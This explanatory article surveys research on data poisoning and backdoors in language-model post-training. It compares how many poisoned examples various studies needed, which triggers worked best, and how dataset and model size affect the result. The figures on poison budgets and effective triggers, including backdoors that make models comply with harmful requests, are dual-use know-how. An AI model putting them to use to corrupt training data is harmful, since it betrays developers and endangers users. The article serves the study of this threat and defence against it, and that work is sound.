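# How many poisoned examples it takes to corrupt a language model in post-training, and whether larger models need fewer

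## Poisoned training data and two ways of counting it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker writes or alters some of the training examples, and the developer trains on them without knowing. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Large language models now learn from millions of examples, many written by people the developer never meets, so it matters a good deal how many of them an attacker would have to write. Researchers have reported this sometimes as a number of examples and sometimes as a percentage of the data. The choice hardly matters for a small dataset, but for a large one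 the two answers can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### The data in post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers turn the model into a usable assistant by training it on much smaller datasets that people or other models have produced for that purpose.

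The standard post-training sequence is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for OpenAI's InstructGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model on prompts paired with desired responses. The next step uses preference data, which consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. A reward model learns from these pairs to score responses, so that a wider gap between two scores means a higher chance that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely while penalising drift from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed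 that a developer can drop both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its method, DPO, trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Datasets have since grown. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) draws on the open Dolci collection, which has 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs, and on UltraFeedback, which has 61,135 preference pairs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of planting text on the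 public web.

### A backdoor and how to score it

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has written or altered to change the model's behaviour. All other examples are called clean. Language-model researchers worry most about poisoning that installs a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. According to NIST, Gu and colleagues installed a backdoor in an image classifier in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing their labels to a class they had chosen. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

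In several of their experiments, Souly and colleagues used a harmless version of the attack that makes a language model answer in German. Most of the training set consists of English questions with English answers, but in the poisoned examples the question contains a particular odd phrase and the answer is in German. If the attack works, the finished model answers English questions in English unless they include the phrase. Language is convenient to test because a checker can tell whether an answer is in German without judging its quality or harm, and stronger models have no advantage on the test.

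Three numbers describe how well such a backdoor has taken hold.

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If 170 of 200 questions with the phrase get German answers, ASR is 85%.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. If 198 of 200 ordinary questions get English answers, it is 99%.
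- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. If a different odd phrase still gets an English answer 180 times in 200, it is 90%.

ASR alone would be a poor measure, because a model that answered everything in German would score 100% even though users would quickly notice. High clean accuracy rules out this case. High near-trigger accuracy rules out a subtler failure, in which the model switches language at any strange phrase rather than only at the attacker's.

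### The poison budget

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples in a training set. The poison rate is k/N, where N is the total number of examples in the set. A set of 1,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, has a poison count of 50 and a poison rate of 5%.

Now imagine training the same model many times, with a different poison count each time, and plotting ASR against k. With no poisoned examples ASR is near zero, because a model has no reason to answer an English question in German. With a great many it approaches 100%. Somewhere between, the curve climbs, and the poison budget is the point at which it crosses a stated level:

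budget(a) = the smallest k for which ASR(k, N, C) ≥ a

Here a is the chosen level of success and C is the training conditions, such as the model, the behaviour the attacker wants, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The number has to be reported with both. In the German-answer experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues passed 80% ASR with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to take an extra, unrequested action once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. They counted a run as successful at 90% ASR, and none of their 161 runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the model, the behaviour, the training method and the required level of success all differ, and the studies don't show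 how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Even under fixed conditions, the crossing point varies between training runs. Each run involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, and near the budget this can decide the outcome. Pallakonda and colleagues ran four trainings with the same poisoned and clean counts, changing only the random seed, and the final ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of the budget, which has to refer to some summary of repeated runs. Souly and colleagues, for instance, highlight the median of five runs at each point in their experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

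What counts as one example depends on the kind of training. In SFT it is a prompt with its response, in preference data a pair of responses with a label, and in pretraining a whole document. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens. A count of examples also leaves out how many times the model trains on each one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, whereas Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained on each poisoned example ten times in their main experiments because they made ten passes.

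### Fixed count, fixed share or slow growth

Suppose 50 poisoned examples suffice in a dataset of 1,000, and the dataset grows to 100,000 while everything else stays the same. On the fixed-count hypothesis, 50 still suffice. On the fixed-share hypothesis, the attacker still needs 5% of the dataset, which is now 5,000 examples. Slow growth is an intermediate possibility, in which the budget rises less than proportionally with the dataset, so the required poison rate keeps falling. The table uses growth with the square root of N as an example.

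| Examples in the set (N) | Fixed count | Growth with the square root of N | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 158 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2,152,112 (the size of Dolci's SFT set) | 50 | about 2,320 | 107,606 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large datasets are hard to corrupt, since hardly anyone could contribute 100,000 examples unnoticed. If a fixed number of examples is enough, adding more clean data gives no protection and makes the poison harder for an auditor to find in a random sample. For the backdoors tested so far, the experimental evidence favours a fixed number.

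The fixed share was nonetheless a reasonable starting point, and theorists have defended a version of it. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to learn a task, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a set of N, up to a constant factor. If one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn the task, will contain one poisoned example on average. With n = 20, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 5,000 in a set of 100,000, as in the fixed-share column. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple classification problems. But it concerns the best possible defence against an attacker who can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. Ordinary fine-tuning does not use an optimal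 defence, so it may tolerate far fewer poisoned examples.

The rate is also the natural unit for a harm other than backdoors, a general loss of quality on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after pretraining on partly corrupted data. In their runs, the relative loss of quality followed a power law in the poison rate ε, roughly C·ε^a, where the exponent a shifted with model size and training time. Clean data directly counteracts this kind of harm, but clean examples without the trigger may have little effect on a backdoor, which concerns only inputs with the trigger. The power law for general quality loss is therefore not evidence that backdoors also follow a law in the poison rate.

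Theory and curve-fitting both support slow growth in the number of poisoned examples needed. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker can succeed by replacing on the order of the square root of N examples (ignoring logarithmic factors), provided the outcome the attacker wants already had some real chance of happening. Growth could also be far slower. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results in which the number needed rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of N. Taking their published coefficients for GPT-3.5-turbo at face value, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number needed. That is nearly a fixed count, but Souly and colleagues caution that many other functions would behave similarly over the range they tested.

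All three hypotheses assume that adding clean data does not help the attacker, but in some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments it made the poison more effective.

### Why one dataset size is not enough

All the columns agree in the first row of the table, and the same problem affects any study that keeps N fixed. Suppose a group trains on 1,000 examples, raises the poison count step by step and finds the crossing at 50. It can correctly report either "50 examples" or "5% of the data", because with N fixed each count corresponds to exactly one rate. A plot against k and a plot against k/N are the same curve with different labels on the horizontal axis. More runs at N = 1,000 therefore can't show whether the crossing depends on the count or the rate.

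Souly and colleagues observe that earlier work on poisoning in post-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the ratio. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of attacks on reasoning models, still reports its results this way, with success rising from zero to over 80% as the poison rate reaches 2%. That rate would mean 20 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 43,000 in one the size of Dolci's. A reader who applies the 2% to a larger dataset is assuming, probably unintentionally, that the fixed-share hypothesis holds.

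Varying the dataset size is necessary, but the results can still mislead if the number of poisoned examples is too high. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), an early study of models that learn from images and their captions, found that 300 poisoned examples gave the same attack success whether the dataset held 50,000 samples or 3,000,000. With 75, success stayed high up to about a million samples and fell at two and three million. Both results are what we would expect if the attack needed a fixed share of the dataset, say 0.006%, even though the 300-example runs alone look like strong evidence for a fixed count. That share is 3 examples at 50,000 samples, 60 at a million, 120 at two million and 180 at three million, so 300 would be enough at every size and 75 would be too few at two and three million. To tell a fixed count from a fixed share, an experimenter has to find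 the smallest number of poisoned examples that works at each of several dataset sizes, which takes many more training runs than showing that one large number works at all of them.

### Model size

The question of whether larger models need fewer poisoned examples is easy to confuse with the separate question about the amount of data, because developers usually pretrain larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Souly and colleagues followed it in their main pretraining runs, so their models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned from roughly 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also used more data for larger models in additional runs, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 15, 40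 and 100 billion tokens, respectively.

When model size and the amount of clean data rise together, their effects are hard to separate. More clean data might dilute the poison and raise the number of poisoned examples needed, while a larger model tends to learn more from each example, which might lower it. If a small model and a large one need the same number, there may be no effect of either kind, or the two may roughly cancel. Anthropic, which ran the pretraining study jointly with two British institutes, put the result under the words "Model size does not matter for poisoning success", but finding the same number across models trained on different amounts of data isn't enough to establish that. Researchers also have to vary the data while holding the model fixed, as Souly and colleagues did for their two smallest models, or vary the model while holding the data fixed. Fine-tuning makes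 the second comparison easy, because a researcher can train a small model and a large one on the same examples.

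## Instruction-tuning studies at a single dataset size

Early evidence on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs in post-training came from instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks phrased as written instructions. Four research groups published studies of poisoning in instruction tuning between May and July 2023. Developers were then collecting instruction data from crowdworkers, users and public collections, and the researchers wanted to know how much damage an outsider could do by contributing a small amount of it. None of the groups set out to vary the size of the dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the dataset.

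### A hundred examples with wrong labels

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the T5 language model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half of the datasets were for classifying sentiment and half were for detecting toxic comments. The attack was meant to make the model treat any text containing a chosen name, usually "James Bond", as positive or harmless. Wan and colleagues put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of the datasets, then tested the model on thirteen tasks it had never trained on. They inserted the name into negative texts and counted how often the model called them positive.

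With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, the 3-billion-parameter version got 92.8% of these texts wrong. A careful reader could have spotted these examples because they had false labels, such as a hostile review marked positive. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled examples, the attack success rate was 55.6% with 100 of them, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Correctly labelled examples are therefore harder to spot but less effective, since 400 of them still did less than 100 mislabelled ones.

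Individual runs were noisy here too. One run of the 11-billion-parameter model, at 200 poisoned examples, broke the upward trend, and the curve for the 3-billion-parameter model rose more or less steadily only after Wan and colleagues averaged three trials.

### A topic as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a subject of conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. They worked with Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and replaced clean examples with poisoned ones, keeping the total the same. In one experiment the attacker wanted negative answers to questions about Joe Biden. A model trained without poisoned examples gave none on 200 test questions. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers were negative. The figure rose to 40% with 52 and 44.5%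 with 520, but using 1,040 brought no further gain.

An ASR of 44.5% is probably close to the maximum, because some of the test questions are about plain facts or Biden's achievements and leave little room for a negative answer. Yan and colleagues also openly instructed text-davinci-003, the stronger OpenAI model that had written Alpaca's training responses, to be subtly negative, and 44.0% of its answers were negative. With 52 poisoned examples in 52,000, the attack reached about nine-tenths of that rate. The poison budget for this behaviour is therefore at most 52 examples if the required ASR is 40%, but probably no number of examples would be enough to reach 80%.

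The ceiling on negative answers also differs between topics. When text-davinci-003 was openly instructed to answer negatively, 76.5% of its answers about OpenAI and 34.0% of its answers about abortion were negative. With 520 poisoned examples, the rates were 72.0% and 32.0%.

A second attack, meant to make the model insert a particular harmless line whenever it wrote Python code, needed many more poisoned examples. With the same model and dataset size, it had no effect until the poison rate reached 0.5%, or 260 examples, and the effect levelled off only at 1,040. A tenth as many examples as the 260 had been enough to turn a quarter of the Biden answers negative. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was hard to learn because it could appear anywhere in the code and had nothing to do with the request.

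### The same count with different contents

The effect of a given number of poisoned examples also depends heavily on their content. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration. It fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 separately on four classification datasets of 3,257 to 7,703 examples and poisoned 1% of each, or 32 to 77 examples. The main attack kept each text and its correct label and reworded only the accompanying instruction, which became the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 95.36% over the four datasets, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within a percentage point of the clean model's.

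Xu and colleagues then tested other triggers on the same datasets with the same numbers of poisoned examples. Inserting a rare word into the text gave an average ASR of 17.07%, and swapping a synonym into the instruction gave 12.40%. Changing only the trigger therefore moved the success rate from about 12% to about 95%.

The relevance of the poisoned examples also matters. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) poisoned between 520 and 5,200 of 52,000 examples so that models would mention a brand or refuse reasonable requests in response to any kind of prompt. It used no trigger, so the attack isn't a backdoor and ASR doesn't apply. Brand mentions rose with the number of poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues tried the same method on their own targets with 520 poisoned examples. Only 10.5% of answers about Biden turned negative, compared with 44.5% for their own attack, and the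 line of code never appeared. The method attaches the attacker's behaviour to randomly chosen instructions. Few of these would have concerned Biden, so most of the 520 examples taught the model little about that topic.

How widely the poisoned examples are spread across tasks can matter just as much. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues trained on 756 tasks and tried to ruin the model's output on any text containing the chosen name. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and changed only how many tasks contained them. With all of them in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, hardly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. With 18 tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run. With 36 tasks, it was between 42.9 and 46.0 points.

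A claim that "100 examples are enough" therefore applies only to examples of a particular kind. The training conditions C in the definition of the poison budget must include the trigger, the relevance of the examples and their distribution over tasks.

### A series from 100 to 400

In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of poisoned examples used to train a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. With an odd word as the trigger, ASR was 82.71% at 100 poisoned examples, 86.84% at 200, 87.25% at 300 and 87.88% at 400. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains from adding poisoned examples level off beyond 200.

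The flattening appears for only one of the three triggers they tried. When the trigger was a statement of the current year, ASR rose from 85.50% at 100 poisoned examples to 89.75% at 200 and 94.85% at 400. With a fixed opening phrase, it rose from 81.20% to 85.90% and then to 89.47%. Even for the one trigger where ASR flattened, the result is not very certain. Li and colleagues describe a test set of 120 harmful requests, which gives a rate near 87% a standard error of about three percentage points, several times the difference between that trigger's results at 200 and 400.

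A more basic weakness is that the series starts at too high a count to pin down the poison budget. All three triggers had already passed 80% ASR at 100 poisoned examples, the lowest count tested, so the budget for 80% ASR is at most 100, but it could be 90 or 10.

The poisoning also weakened the model's refusals when the trigger was absent. In the benchmark's main results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model poisoned with the odd word complied with 35.40% of harmful requests that did not contain the word, up from 21.05% before fine-tuning. Part of the backdoor's measured success therefore came from this general weakening, which a user might notice without knowing any trigger.

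Li and colleagues don't specify the poison rate in this series or name the model they used for it. In their main experiment on harmful requests, they mixed 400 poisoned examples with 400 clean ones, a rate of 50%. If they kept the 400 clean examples throughout the series, the rate rose from 20% to 50% as they added poisoned examples, but if they used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, it stayed at 50%.

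### The results side by side

The table collects the main results. Where a cell holds several values, they are in the same order across the row.

| Study | Model | Dataset size | Poison count | Poison rate | Target behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, wrong labels | T5, 3 billion parameters | about 5,000 | 100 | about 2% | Negative text with a chosen name rated positive | 92.8% |
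| Wan and colleagues, correct labels | T5, 3 billion parameters | about 5,000 | 100; 200; 400 | about 2%; 4%; 8% | Same | 55.6%; 71.6%; 77.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 6,920 | 69 | 1% | Film review rated positive | 99.31% |
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 7,703 | 77 | 1% | Forum post rated hateful | 94.53% |
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 3,257 | 32 | 1% | Tweet rated angry | 88.49% |
| Xu and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | 4,952 | 49 | 1% | Question classed as being about an abbreviation | 99.12% |
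| Yan and colleagues | Alpaca 7B | 52,000 | 26; 52; 520 | 0.05%; 0.1%; 1% | Negative answers about Joe Biden | 26%; 40%; 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues | Alpaca 7B | 52,000 | 520 | 1% | Fixed line inserted in Python code | 39.6% |
| Li and colleagues, odd word | not stated | not stated | 100; 200; 300; 400 | unknown | Compliance with harmful requests | 82.71%; 86.84%; 87.25%; 87.88% |

Tens to hundreds of poisoned examples were often enough to change a model's behaviour clearly and specifically. In the studies that give a dataset size, these were a small part of the data, as few as 26 examples in 52,000. A single contributor to a public dataset could plausibly write that many. But the range is not an upper limit. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for their date-triggered behaviour, and researchers who set out to demonstrate an attack have an obvious reason to choose targets on which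 it works.

The ASR column can't be used to rank the models or the attacks, because the studies measure success differently. Wan and colleagues count wrong labels on negative texts, while Yan and colleagues use another language model to judge whether an answer sounds negative in one experiment and search for an exact line of code in the other. The models' rates before poisoning also differ, and on one of the sentiment tests in *BackdoorLLM*, the original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already had an attack success rate of 53.66%.

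Some behaviours are also harder to install than others. With the current-year trigger on that model, Li and colleagues reached 54.91% when the aim was a stock refusal but only 5.08% when it was a hostile remark in the answer, though they drew the training instructions for both from the same source. The amount of training also differs between studies. Wan and colleagues made ten passes through their data, while Yan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each made three, so 100 poisoned examples meant 1,000 exposures in the first study and 300 in the other two.

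The table does not show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset, because the studies differ in model, target and training as well as dataset size. Wan and colleagues had strong results with 100 poisoned examples in about 5,000, and Yan and colleagues had nearly their full effect on the Biden questions with 52 in 52,000, which would fit a fixed count. But Xu and colleagues succeeded with 1% of a few thousand examples, and the code attack on Alpaca began to work at 0.5% of 52,000 and levelled off at 2%, which would fit a fixed share.

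Xu and colleagues used the same method on four datasets of different sizes. Comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned examples, because each dataset poses a different task and, with the poison rate fixed at 1%, the number rises with dataset size. ASR was lowest on the smallest dataset and second lowest on the largest, which fits neither hypothesis and probably reflects differences between the tasks.

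## Experiments that add clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments that fine-tuned models on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed hardly changed with the size of the dataset. Researchers have since repeated the test with other behaviours. Most of them also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but a study of an attack without a trigger found that the share matters more.

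### Llama and harmful requests

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refuses harmful requests. In the main experiment, the attacker tried to make it comply whenever a three-word trigger followed the request, using poisoned examples that showed it doing so. For every poisoned example, Souly and colleagues added a clean one in which the model refused a harmful request that had no trigger. They filled the rest of the set with ordinary instruction data. With 50 poisoned examples, there were therefore 50 refusals, and the number of ordinary examples rose from 900 in a set of 1,000 to 99,900 in a set of 100,000.

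They shuffled the examples, made one pass through them at a constant learning rate, and updated the model after every 32 examples. Training on the smallest set took about 31 updates, and with 50 poisoned examples, most updates included at least one. Training on the largest set took 3,125 updates, of which at least 3,075 included none. If clean training between poisoned examples weakened their effect, that should have been visible with the largest set.

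Adding clean data made little difference. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned examples along nearly the same curve at every dataset size. The experiment used only questions that the original Llama refused, so any compliance had to come from the fine-tuning. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied.

Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high across the dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues examined one model in more detail, chosen at random from those trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. The model had learned the trigger fairly precisely, since it refused 93% of harmful requests followed by a similar but wrong phrase.

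The same model did worse than the original on standard tests, but the poison doesn't seem to be the reason. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original Llama answered 95% correctly and the poisoned model 75%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no poison scored 50%, so a developer who saw the drop would have no particular reason to suspect an attack. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to format, because their training data had no multiple-choice questions.

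### GPT-3.5-turbo on two tasks

Souly and colleagues repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again had little effect, but the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach a high ASR than it did on Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its service. The service may use a different training method or learning rate, and the models may also differ in size.

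For the other task, the German-answer backdoor, Souly and colleagues drew the clean questions from a pool of 125,000 and trained on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, updating the model after every example. At all three sizes, the attack passed 80% ASR with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, a poison rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest.

Even the reading of these results least favourable to a fixed number gives little support to the idea that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. On that reading, the attack needed 50 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 90 in the largest, a 1.8-fold increase while the dataset grew a hundredfold. The number would have reached 500 if it had grown with the square root of dataset size, and 5,000 if it had stayed a fixed share.

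A smaller shift could have gone unnoticed, because Souly and colleagues ran each setting of this task only one to three times, with the fewest repeats at 100,000 examples, where runs took the most compute. Near the budget, a few more or fewer poisoned examples can change the result substantially. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested every count from 15 to 24 on a different backdoor, with three runs at each. Mean ASR rose from 31% at 15 poisoned examples to 94% at 24. At 20, the mean was 73%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between runs. Given this variation, one run per setting can't show whether the budget at 100,000 examples was, for example, ten poisoned examples higher than at 1,000.

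### The fitted curves

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that summarise the results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for one that fits the data. With n for the number of examples in the set and β for the number of poisoned ones, the equation for Llama is:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

With no poisoned examples, the exponent 0.86^β equals 1 and ASR is 0.86/n, which is nearly zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so n raised to that exponent approaches 1 and ASR approaches 86%.

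To find the budget for 80% ASR, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for β:

1. Dividing both sides by 0.86 gives n^(−0.86^β) = 0.930.
2. Taking natural logarithms gives 0.86^β × ln n = 0.0723.
3. Taking logarithms again gives β = ln(ln n / 0.0723) / 0.151.

β is about 30 for n = 1,000, where ln n is 6.91, and about 34 for n = 100,000, where ln n is 11.51. Because β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, squaring the dataset size, for example from 1,000 to a million, raises β by fewer than five poisoned examples.

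Adding clean data lowers the ASR more when an attack has slightly too few poisoned examples than when it has more than enough. With 20 poisoned examples, the equation gives an ASR of 61% at n = 1,000 and 49% at n = 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%.

The equation shouldn't be used for attack success rates much above 80%, because it can't produce a rate above 86%. It implies that no number of poisoned examples would reach 90%, but the model that Souly and colleagues picked at random scored 96%.

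For the German-answer task on GPT-3.5-turbo, the printed equation is:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for 80% ASR gives about 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 37 at n = 100,000, clearly below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. The likely cause is rounding. Souly and colleagues printed the base of the inner power to one decimal place, so 0.9 could be anything between 0.85 and 0.95, and the result varies greatly over that range.

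| Equation | Budget at n = 1,000 | At n = 10,000 | At n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as printed | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, base 0.85 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, base 0.90 (as printed) | 32 | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, base 0.94 | 54 | 59 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, base 0.95 | 65 | 71 | 76 |

A base of 0.94 would make the equation agree with the experiments and would still be printed as 0.9. Souly and colleagues report an average error of under one percentage point for this fit, but the printed version misses by far more, which also suggests rounding. At 40 poisoned examples in 1,000, the printed equation gives an ASR of 91%, whereas the trained models passed 80% only at 50 or more. The Llama equation is printed to two decimals, so rounding affects it much less. Varying its inner base between 0.855 and 0.865 moves the budget at n = 1,000 only from 29 to 31.

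Rounding affects the size of the budget more than the conclusion about clean data. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about 5 poisoned examples to the budget with a base of 0.90 and about 11 with a base of 0.95. Both increases are very small compared with the hundredfold growth in the dataset.

Souly and colleagues warn against taking the formulas too seriously, because adding or removing a few data points, or changing the operations the program may use, can produce a different equation. They allowed addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and chose the simplest sufficiently accurate equation that contained ASR, n and β. Taken literally, this rule guarantees n a place in the formula, so its presence is weak evidence that the budget grows at all. (Their equation for continued pretraining contains no n, so they may not have applied the rule everywhere.)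 The fits are best read as a summary of results between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. They don't show whether the budget is fixed or grows very slowly, and they give no good basis for predicting it in a set of several million.

### What the clean data consisted of

In the harmful-request experiments, the training data always contained as many refusals as poisoned examples, so half of the harmful requests carried the trigger whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The larger sets added only ordinary instruction data, unrelated to harmful requests. These experiments do not rule out that the poisoned share of relevant examples matters, because they never changed that share.

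A developer's safety training might include 5,000 refusals unrelated to the attacker. Fifty poisoned examples would then make up about 1% of the harmful requests instead of half, and the Llama experiments don't show whether 50 would still be enough. They also don't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the poisoned examples, because the two increased together.

The German-answer experiments partly fill this gap. Their clean examples were questions of the same general kind as the poisoned ones, with English answers and no trigger. The share of poison among similar examples therefore did fall a hundredfold, yet the budget stayed between 50 and 90. But even the smallest set had more than 900 such clean examples, so this result is little evidence of what happens when they are scarce. The experiments also tested a behaviour that nobody had trained the model to avoid, whereas Llama had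 learned to refuse harmful requests before the attack.

In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, unrelated instruction data weakened a backdoor, while closely matching clean data strengthened it. Because the type of clean data can matter this much, Souly and colleagues' results support only the claim that large amounts of ordinary instruction data barely protect Llama against this attack, and that large amounts of ordinary question-answering data barely protect GPT-3.5-turbo against the German one. They don't establish that adding clean data makes no difference in general.

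Both behaviours are also simple. In its summary of the joint project, Anthropic describes the setup as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Complying with harmful requests is not low-stakes, but the model could already do it and had only learned to refuse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and they suggest studying harmful actions by AI agents.

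### Repetitions with other behaviours

The closest repetition came a month later. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The poisoned examples contained no harmful answers and taught the model only to respond "Sure" to a harmful request that carried the trigger. The researchers tested whether the model would then go on to give a harmful answer.

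At every dataset size, the share of triggered requests that the Llama models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% between about 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The share that got harmful answers levelled off at 60% to 80% beyond about 50 poisoned examples. The smaller model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of requests without the trigger. Tan and colleagues took the median of three runs and tested each model on 100 requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

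GPT-3.5-turbo, by contrast, almost always answered only "Sure" to requests with the trigger once it was trained on more than about 50 poisoned examples. This threshold was the same in datasets of 1,000 and 2,500 examples. Tan and colleagues tried up to 400 poisoned examples, but no number was enough to make it answer these requests harmfully. On requests without the trigger, the larger dataset cut the rate of harmful answers from about 15% to nearly zero.

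Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful request from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples before they reliably said "Sure". This change in content tripled the number needed, whereas a tenfold change in dataset size had no clear effect on it. The study is a limited check on Souly and colleagues' work because its main experiments also included one refusal for each poisoned example, so half of the harmful requests were again poisoned.

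Pallakonda and colleagues used their date-triggered backdoor to study the open question about agents. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181, and drew both from the same pool of conversations. The clean data was therefore closely related to the poison, unlike most of the clean data in the Llama experiments.

The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples. As further evidence, they sort all 161 runs by poison rate.

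| Poison rate | Runs reaching 90% ASR |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

Overall, success rises with the poison rate, from none of the runs to all of them. The paper reports no steady trend because success was less common at 35–45% than at 25–35%, but that conclusion is too strong, since the dip is small enough to be chance. We would expect this rise even if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, because runs with more poisoned examples also tend to have a higher poison rate.

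A better argument is that no fixed share of poison can explain both the failures and the successes. At the smallest clean count, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even though just under 750 made up nearly half of the data. But 24 runs with a poison rate below 35% succeeded, all of them with at least 750 poisoned examples. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison needed behaved more like a fixed count than a fixed share, although the count was roughly ten times larger.

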